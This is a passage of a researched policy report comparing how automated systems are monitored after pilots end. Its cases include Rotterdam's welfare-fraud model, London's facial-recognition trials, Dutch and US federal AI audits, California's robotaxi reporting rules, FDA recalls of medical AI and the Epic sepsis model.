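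The journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the code and the model. The city accidentally sent them training data inside a file of charts. To isolate the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Records set to female were 1.25 times as likely to be placed in the highest-risk tenth as those set to male. Speaking Dutch poorly rather than well made a person 2.2 times as likely to be placed in that group, and a profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be placed there as a profile of a single Dutch man.

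These experiments show how the model treated people but not whether it flagged the right people, because the city withheld the outcomes of past investigations. The training data also represented the city's welfare recipients poorly. People under 27 made up about 7 per cent of recipients but only 0.4 per cent of the data (52 people), even though age influenced the score more than any other variable.

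According to the register entry, the algorithm did not process age. The entry may describe a planned revision, but the model Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021 did process age.

Rotterdam added checks after the suspension. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Jaarverslag Algoritmeadviesraad 2022-2023* (2024) is the first report of a new advisory board on algorithms, and the city evaluated its own procedures after questions from the national data protection authority. The audit office carried out a second review at the council's request, and its report was much less critical than the first, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. By then Rotterdam had stopped using the model, and the city later abandoned a replacement because it could not rule out bias.

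### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and February 2019. Cameras scanned people's faces in public, software compared them with a watch-list, and officers decided whether to stop anyone the software matched. In the final trials, the list contained only people wanted for violent offences, and officers handed out leaflets explaining the technology, according to Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report* (2019). The trials could still be intrusive. The force fined one man who covered his face during a test, according to the technology news site The Register (2019).

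The police commissioned an independent study of the last six trials. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, examined how the force had run the trials, whether they complied with human rights law, and how well the software worked. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports that only eight of 42 matches were correct and that the researchers urged the force to stop testing. The force criticized the findings.

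The 34 wrong matches were 81 per cent of all matches, which matters to an officer deciding whether to trust one. If the cameras had scanned 30,000 faces, a passer-by's chance of being wrongly matched would have been only about 0.1 per cent. A police force can accurately quote the lower figure even when most of its software's matches are wrong.

The force moved to routine use in early 2020. It has since published counts of alerts from its deployments, and in 2023 the National Physical Laboratory reported on how accurately the software matched people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. These checks are useful but narrower than the study of the trials, which also covered police conduct and the law. Fussey and Murray studied the software and watch-lists of 2018 and early 2019, so their results cannot show whether the technology later improved.

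### What made officials act

| System | Who examined the pilot | What ended or shrank | What remained | Who found the main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | The city, in a harmless test and then a live pilot | The study of caseworkers' bias | Caseworkers' screening | City analysts, before and during the live pilot |
| Allegheny tool | No separate pilot, but Stanford's contract predated launch | The first study, after version 1 | A second study and published reports | Stanford's team, within about two and a half years |
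| Rotterdam model | No known outside examiner | No pilot scrutiny to end | Random checks and internal accuracy tests | The audit office and the city, after about four years |
| London trials | Two academics, at the last six trials | The academics' access | Alert counts and laboratory tests | The academics, about three years after the first trial |

Funding made the Stanford studies possible, and it probably mattered that Allegheny committed the money before anyone knew the results. But the Metropolitan Police also commissioned a study and then rejected its findings. Rotterdam had already paid for the random checks and the bias script, and lacked only someone whose job was to use them.

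An outside body helped most where the agency had neglected its own evidence. Rotterdam's auditors could publish without the city's permission, and the city acted within a year. Amsterdam's own staff found the bias, so independence was less important there than a good test and an official willing to cancel the project. Published data mostly helped outsiders check afterwards what had happened. The evidence contradicted claims in two register entries, so publishing a description of a system is a weak safeguard unless someone corrects it.

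Amsterdam came closest to having a rule for stopping. It decided in advance to find out whether the model was fair and outperformed caseworkers, and the team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. This is probably the most useful feature to copy, although a fixed threshold and a larger sample would have made the decision easier to defend.

Even a pilot with a clear rule for stopping can harm people before it ends. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. Amsterdam's first test partly avoided this problem by using real applications without any consequences for applicants. But it did not predict the live results, so such a test can reduce the number of people exposed to a faulty model but cannot replace a live trial.

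Four cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. Amsterdam and Rotterdam both stopped their models after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the national government, and fear of another scandal might explain both decisions. All four systems are also unusually well documented, and a city that quietly dropped a bad model or kept a good one would be much harder to find. Allegheny's repeated studies don't prove that studying the tool improved it, which would require a comparison with a similar county that used the same tool without evaluators.

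## Government audits of how many systems are monitored

Auditors in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain have tried to count how many automated systems are monitored. Their surveys cover hundreds or thousands of systems, but they mostly record whether an agency has assessed the risks or has a process for monitoring. They contain very little about what the monitoring found.

### The Dutch audits of 2022 and 2024

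After reporting favourably on two tax models in 2019, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined algorithms across central government. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) called continuous monitoring necessary, and included in it maintaining an algorithm and checking that it still complied with current law. The court found one case in which the responsible minister had no information on an algorithm's quality and referred the auditors to the supplier.

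The Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms and found that six failed to meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The court drew up the requirements itself because the government had none. Some of the algorithms did simple work, such as finding the right address for a traffic fine, while others partly automated decisions such as awarding housing benefit.

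*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the court chose the nine algorithms using a risk analysis, so two-thirds is not an estimate for the government as a whole. An algorithm could also fail the audit for reasons other than poor monitoring, such as weak data security. The court pointed out that switching an algorithm off has risks too. After the Social Insurance Bank withdrew one that assessed applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

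The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 government organisations, which listed 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. It classes 167 of them as experimental, and DutchNews (2024) reports that 120 were in regular use. The other 146 probably include systems that organisations had dropped. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the 433. Only 5 per cent, or about 22 systems, appeared in the public Algorithm Register.

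An office can assess a system's risks before launch and never look at the system again, so a risk assessment does not count as monitoring. But the court also concluded that the government did not know whether many of its systems worked as intended, which monitoring is meant to establish. The police had 23 systems and the employee insurance agency had 10, while 88 per cent of the organisations had at most three. An organisation with one or two systems probably has nobody whose main job is to check them.

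In its news release, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the court warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. The EU's AI Act attaches heavier duties to high-risk systems, and the organisations that would have to carry out those duties have a say in how their systems are classified.

The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024) contains the responsible minister's replies to a parliamentary committee's questions about the survey. The court's topic page, *ICT and open data*, lists no later audit of AI, and its newest entry, from January 2025, is about cloud services. Without a second survey, nobody can say how many of the 167 experiments went into routine use or whether anyone still checks them.

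### What the American rules require

On 3 April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that uses such as forecasting crime, detecting benefit fraud and identifying people in public places by their faces are high-impact.

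These rules would not have covered some of the systems behind well-known scandals. OMB's definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people, such as Robodebt's income averaging. The Dutch benefits model would count as AI, but an agency could argue that it was not a principal basis for any decision, because an official reviewed every case the model picked. OMB says only that a use can be high-impact even with human oversight.

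For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system
- monitor it while it is in use
- train its operators
- provide human oversight
- offer people a human review and an appeal where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public.

The monitoring must include testing and periodic human review "where feasible". Agencies must design it to detect changes to the system, its data or its setting, which covers both drift and version change. They must also state in the impact assessment when they will reassess the system, including after any significant modification. The reviewer may work for the same agency, and OMB does not specify how often an agency should test, how large a fall in accuracy matters, or whether anyone outside the agency should see the results.

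Agencies had 365 days to comply, until 3 April 2026, and after that had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. The Biden administration had already imposed similar versions of most of the practices in March 2024. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* reports that, by an early count, 206 of the 227 uses then in the stricter categories received extensions of up to a year.

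An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice. The officer must explain in writing why following it would increase risk overall or seriously impede a critical operation, renew the waiver every year, and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary.

### Why a federal pilot can get less scrutiny

M-25-21 exempts pilots from the minimum practices on four conditions:

1. The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
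2. The chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification.
3. Where possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
4. The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The memorandum does not limit how long a pilot can last or how many cases it can cover. It also does not ask for an outside evaluator, a comparison group or a final report, which made the Los Angeles and Shreveport policing trials informative. On paper, a federal pilot therefore gets less scrutiny than the same system in full use, although pilots are usually said to get more. An agency that did only what the rules require would begin formal monitoring at roll-out.

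There is a reasonable case for exempting pilots. An agency may learn more about a tool from a few weeks of real use than from a long assessment beforehand, a small pilot can harm only a limited number of people, and a good agency can still hire an evaluator. But even Amsterdam's small pilot put people through needless investigations, and the exemption gives agencies a reason to keep calling a system a pilot.

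### What agencies report about monitoring

Federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells them to list each use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. Agencies have to answer the questions about safeguards only for deployed, high-impact uses. The monitoring question is multiple choice and covers whether there is a process to identify adverse impacts. The form has no field for when anyone last used that process or what they found.

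*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the American think tank Brookings, counts more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory, 69 per cent more than the year before. Part of the growth came from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it had started to include research and development, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

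*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register built from OMB's data, tallies agencies' answers about monitoring for the 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported established monitoring for 40 and monitoring in progress for 87, and gave no answer for the other 318.

Agencies may monitor more than 9 per cent of their high-impact AI. A blank answer does not mean that a system is unmonitored, and many of the blanks are for pilots and unfinished systems, for which agencies did not have to answer. The tally may also miss answers that agencies added around the April deadline, when the Department of Veterans Affairs alone filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses.

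Most of the 87 uses with monitoring in progress were probably already operating while their agencies were still setting it up, since only deployed uses have to answer the monitoring question. None of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, and continuous monitoring was still in progress, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information on safeguards.

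### Changing the label

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the April 2026 risk management deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every AI use that did not meet the standards. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring as in progress and the independent review as not completed. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted an update.

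An agency can also end its duty to follow the minimum practices by relabeling a system. The changes below come from that article and from FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), which covers the department's late update in July.

| Agency | System | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Four high-impact uses | Deployed | Pre-deployment or retired |
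| Energy | Two Microsoft and Copilot assistants at a national laboratory | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Records management | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Customs and Border Protection | Mobile identity checks for travellers | High-impact | Presumed high-impact, but determined not to be |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Licence-plate capture and analysis | Deployed | Pilot |

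Some of these changes may be correct. An office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and OMB asked agencies to retire systems that cannot meet the standard. The two changes at Homeland Security are harder to defend. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for its change and erased the safeguard answers it had already published. ICE's licence-plate tool had been operating since September 2025, and all its safeguard fields were marked "in progress". When ICE moved the tool back to "pilot", it deleted those fields without explaining what had changed.

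The American rules give an exemption to systems labelled "pilot", so a doubtful use of the label matters more than it did in the British programmes that Jowell criticised. But ICE's change is a single case and does not prove that the agency meant to avoid the rules.

Agencies appear to have downgraded a minority of uses. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses in the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those in the stricter categories in 2024, 175 were high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. The 32 included nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

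That test leaves a lot to the agency's judgement. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to say whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis. Agencies judged that 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB's list presumes they are, and gave them a separate label. The government's personnel office has since advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact.

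Agencies have hardly used waivers, which leave more of a record than relabelling does. FedScoop identified one waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact.

### What the federal auditors checked

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has spent much of its effort checking whether the inventories are complete. In an early review, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, and produced its first in March 2026. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general told it in September 2026 to improve how it classifies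 high-impact uses.

A complete inventory can still include little about how a system performs. In February 2026, GAO found that Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) describes the entry for Mobile Fortify, an app ICE officers use to identify people by face and fingerprint. According to the entry, "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but it includes no results or error rate. Customs and Border Protection operates the matching models, and ICE does not test or evaluate them.

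GAO looked at monitoring more directly in the Department of Defense, which does not have to publish an inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, counts 378 reported AI uses there, though officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO picked ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI use. Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The seven respondents were also describing plans, and GAO would have to return later to check whether the monitoring took place.

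The department may lack the staff to follow up. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the department's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because of competing tasks.

Buying a system from a supplier makes monitoring harder. In a 2026 review of federal AI purchases, GAO recorded concerns about monitoring performance, models getting worse over time, and obtaining rights to the necessary data. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72 per cent of the deployed uses for which agencies disclosed the origin. An agency that cannot see inside a model can still test its answers, as M-25-21 requires before deployment, but it needs staff to run the tests and a contract that allows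 them.

### Britain's pilots and transparency records

The British reviews found that the government was still mostly trying AI out. In autumn 2023 the National Audit Office surveyed public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of the 87 that replied, 37 per cent had deployed AI and 70 per cent were piloting it or planning to use it. The Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, reported in March 2025 that the government had no systematic way to collect and share lessons from its pilots. It also found few examples of successful use at scale.

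Departments are supposed to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. A missing record does not mean that a department has stopped monitoring a tool, but without these records outsiders have no list of tools to ask about. The British figures measure adoption and disclosure, so they cannot be used to estimate how many deployed systems are still monitored.

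### Following one system from pilot to full use

None of these datasets shows how closely people examined the same systems at each stage from pilot to full use. The Dutch survey covers a single point in time. The American inventories come closest, because agencies repeat them every year and record what stage each use has reached.

Matching entries from year to year is difficult. OMB requires a permanent identifier for each use but lets agencies remove it from their public lists, and not every agency keeps one. The form has a single date field for the start of either the pilot or full operation, so a new entry can erase the pilot's start date. An agency must list a retired system in one more inventory and can then drop it.

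The recorded stages are also sometimes wrong. According to FedScoop, ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as pre-deployment in the January 2026 inventory, then gave its deployment date as June 2025 in the July update. In the January inventory, the Coast Guard listed a tool for spotting people in the water as a pilot, although the tool had been in operation since September 2024.

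The inventories leave out intelligence and national security uses, and agencies can report 20 common commercial uses, such as drafting text or writing code, without listing each one. EconoTimes also cites an earlier audit by Homeland Security's inspector general, which found that the department had left 66 uses on its internal list out of its public one without a formal justification.

Agencies have to answer the safeguard questions only for deployed systems, so better record-keeping alone would not measure a decline in scrutiny. A pilot with an outside evaluator and daily manual checks can look the same in the inventory as one that nobody examined. If the evaluated pilot lost its evaluator at roll-out and the agency then reported a monitoring process, its record would appear to improve. OMB could fix this by asking the same few questions about pilots and deployed systems, including who last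 tested the system, when, on which version and with what result.

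## Records of medical AI and driverless cars after launch

US federal agencies have to describe safeguards only for AI they have already deployed. By contrast, from 2018 until April 2026, California required companies to file detailed reports on driverless cars they were testing, but not on those in commercial service. Like driverless cars, medical AI has a formal launch date, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a device onto the market. Scrutiny before and after launch is therefore easier to compare in these two fields than in most public agencies.

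### California's permits and reports

Driverless car companies in California need permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a human driver ready to take over, testing without one, and deployment, which means commercial service. Under the 2018 rules, only companies with a deployment permit could charge passengers.

According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, companies testing autonomous vehicles had to report crashes to the DMV. They also had to file a yearly summary of miles driven and disengagements, which are moments when the automation switches off or the test driver takes control. The DMV required neither crash nor disengagement reports for cars under a deployment permit. Disengagement records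 therefore stopped after launch, but crash records continued because the DMV still received crash data in practice and federal rules required crash reports whatever permit a company held.

Companies drove about 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service there, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, or about 22 million a year. The disengagement reports therefore probably covered less than half of the recent driving.

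### What the disengagement reports measured

Disengagements were a poor measure of safety. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules, the DMV says that companies had to report every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Suppose one company tests in a busy city centre and tells its drivers to take over whenever in doubt, and they do so 100 times in 10,000 miles. Another tests on quiet suburban roads and records 10 over the same distance. The second company looks ten times safer, although its cars may be worse. A company could also improve its figures by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

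But some disengagements were serious. In October 2021 a rounding error switched off the software in a Pony.ai test car, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. If a company's disengagement figures rose suddenly while its roads and instructions to drivers stayed the same, a bad software update could have been the cause. But the DMV received only a yearly summary, so it might have learned of the rise many months later.

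Once cars were in service, the DMV also lacked reports on a more common problem, cars that stopped in traffic and could not continue. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority described emergency calls about stalled cars that had blocked lanes for minutes to hours. It thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because many happened late at night when few people were around. According to the California Assembly, the DMV knew of such incidents only through social media and news reports, so its oversight of them depended on complaints.

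### The Cruise suspension

In August 2023 another state regulator allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run its robotaxis commercially around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency workers, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could penalize companies only by suspending or revoking a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

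On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet. The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*.

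The DMV acted 22 days after the crash, far faster than any authority stopped Robodebt or the Dutch benefits model, but the crash was public from the start. The DMV still did not have a full account of it, and said that Cruise had failed to disclose all the details, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. The California Assembly mentions claims that Cruise paused its video before the part that showed the dragging. A duty to report disengagements would not have solved this problem, because Cruise held the evidence and decided how much of it to show. Cruise never regained its driverless permit, and General Motors closed the robotaxi service.

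### The rules of 2026

The DMV published draft rules in August 2024, formally proposed them in April 2025, revised them twice after public comment and adopted them on 28 April 2026. Several reporting duties now continue after launch.

| Report to the DMV | Testing, 2018 rules | Deployment, 2018 rules | Testing, 2026 rules | Deployment, 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
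| Miles driven | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disengagements | Yes | No | No | No |
| System failures | Only as disengagements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cars stranded in traffic | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | No | No | Yes | No |

System failures replace disengagements as the main measure of reliability. In testing, companies report a driver's takeover only if a fault kept the software from driving reliably. This excludes precautionary takeovers, but the company has to judge which takeovers count. The industry had opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting, and the DMV accepted its argument that other measures were better indicators of safety.

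The reports on stranded cars are probably the most useful addition for robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. They must include how long each stop lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and emergency dispatchers had to call the company 31 times, with one caller waiting on hold for 53 minutes.

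The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet, area or hours without suspending its permit. From July 2026, police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). But the rules set no penalty for these notices, and they require the company, rather than the police, to forward them to the DMV.

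The DMV also dropped a proposal that would have helped it keep up with version changes. Companies applying to test without a driver must describe their safety case, the argument and evidence that their cars are safe. The proposal would have made them submit an updated version within ten working days of any material change. Companies objected that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome, so they now submit a description only when they apply or when the DMV asks for one. They still need approval for major changes to what the system can do or where it operates, but they can release smaller software updates without giving the DMV new safety evidence.

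### Clearance and recalls of medical AI

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. By 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices, more than three-quarters of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Clearance does not require a prospective study on patients, so many devices enter routine use without a pilot that could have revealed their faults.

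After launch, device manufacturers must report certain harms and malfunctions to the FDA, while doctors may do so voluntarily. A manufacturer may then recall the device, which can mean correcting or withdrawing it. Unlike repeated measurement of accuracy, this reporting depends on someone noticing a problem and connecting it to the device.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Most were for diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the 182 recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

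A few devices with many recalls could distort that percentage, and makers of recently cleared devices have had little time to issue late recalls. The team's estimates for individual devices avoid both problems. About 3.4 per cent of devices were first recalled within a year of clearance, another 3.1 per cent in the next two years and 1.7 per cent in the two years after that. The risk of a first recall was highest in the first year, as one would expect if pre-launch testing had missed faults that ordinary use exposed.

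Recalls may have declined later because makers had fixed the worst faults or because hospitals had stopped looking for new ones, and recall records do not show which. The records also omit software updates that the maker did not label as recalls. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recorded recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a similar list of 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Makers had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent of those with one, but the evidence for a link was weak after the team adjusted for other differences. Makers had also recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combined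 software with hardware, compared with 2.1 per cent of standalone programs. Hardware adds faults of its own, but operators may also notice a broken scanner more easily than a program that has begun to miss slightly more tumours.

### How many hospitals check their models

Hospitals also use predictive models for tasks such as spotting patients who may deteriorate, scheduling appointments and preparing bills. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65 per cent used such models, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota. Of those, 61 per cent had checked the models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 per cent had checked them for bias.

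The next year's survey also asked about monitoring after launch. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report the results for hospitals that used predictive models:

| Check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
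| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

In 2024, more hospitals had checked most of their models for accuracy than monitored most of them after launch. This fits the idea that scrutiny falls after launch, but the gap is modest, and the accuracy question did not distinguish checks made before launch from later ones. Checks also became more common between 2023 and 2024, which suggests that hospitals were becoming more careful. About half of all hospitals did not respond to the survey, and those that did were reporting on their own conduct. Of the hospitals using models, 18 per cent did not know whether anyone monitored the models. The survey did not cover how often hospitals repeated their checks or what they found.

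Money seems to affect whether hospitals check their models locally. Hospitals with high operating margins, those in larger groups and those that built their own models were more likely to do so, according to Healthcare Dive. Most hospitals buy at least some of their models, usually from the company that supplies their patient records software. The supplier can spread the cost of developing a model across hundreds of customers, but each hospital has to pay staff to check whether the model works on its own patients.

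Hospitals that do little to check their predictive models may still adopt new AI tools quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that about a third of hospitals with predictive models did not check most of them for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after launch. Of those hospitals, 28 per cent had already added a generative AI tool to their patient records.

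### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The first independent test appeared three years later. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model's scores for 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays and still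 missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases.

Part of the difference came from how Epic defined success. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. It could therefore be credited with predicting sepsis that a doctor already suspected, much as Chicago's list could be credited with predicting arrests it had helped bring about. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

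Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021), the hospital itself had adopted this threshold, which was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC.

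Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. This is a real benefit, but the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or about 38 stays with alerts for each of those patients. Staff who keep getting false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. False alarms remained common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within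 12 hours.

The results also show why each hospital needs its own check. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the Michigan hospital had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100, and the Emory hospitals in Georgia had to set theirs at 37. At Emory's threshold, the Michigan hospital would have missed many more cases.

In August 2025, three years after Epic released the new version, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one. Unlike RAND's study of Chicago's first list, the 2021 evaluation still described software in daily use, and many hospitals had not acted on its findings. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic objected that a recent review mostly covered its older models. This was correct, but the review still mattered to the hospitals using those models. Epic added that it advises customers to validate models locally,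 which leaves the work and its cost with the hospital.

Even a hospital that pays for monitoring may struggle to detect drift. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered tests and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could make the model look more accurate than it was. The team calls this a known problem with "no standard solution". Sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the hospitals switched versions, which suggests the effect was small here. But the researchers collected their data in the first 2 to 18 months after each launch, so they could not tell whether the model would stay accurate for years.

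### Why some errors are easier to find

When a driverless car hits someone or blocks a street, there are witnesses and often video. Even so, the DMV needed outsiders to tell it about stalled cars, and the company did not give it the full story of the Cruise crash. Oversight that relies on complaints is faster when failures are visible, but investigators still need access to the company's data.

A missed case of sepsis is less obvious, because staff may blame the infection or a slow laboratory rather than the model. But a patient the model misses usually becomes visibly ill within days, and the hospital records the test results and treatment. The Michigan researchers could therefore measure the model's errors from ordinary records, without waiting for complaints.

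A benefits agency often has no such record. When someone pays a false debt because they have lost their old payslips, the file looks the same as if the debt were real. Someone who receives too little may never find out. The agency will find these mistakes only if it looks for them, for example with random checks like Rotterdam's.

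## Experiments on people who check automated decisions

After roll-out, the person who reviews a system's outputs is often the only one still looking for its mistakes. Psychologists have studied people in this position for decades, mostly in flight simulators, hospitals and airports, and they describe two common failings. Automation complacency is lax monitoring of a machine that usually works. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice instead of one's own judgement, which leads people to overlook problems the machine did not flag or to act on wrong advice.

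### Steady machines and rare errors

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine was meant to detect malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants detected far fewer of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

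When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Complacency therefore seems to depend on competing demands for attention, which a caseworker with a backlog has. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that experts become complacent too, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

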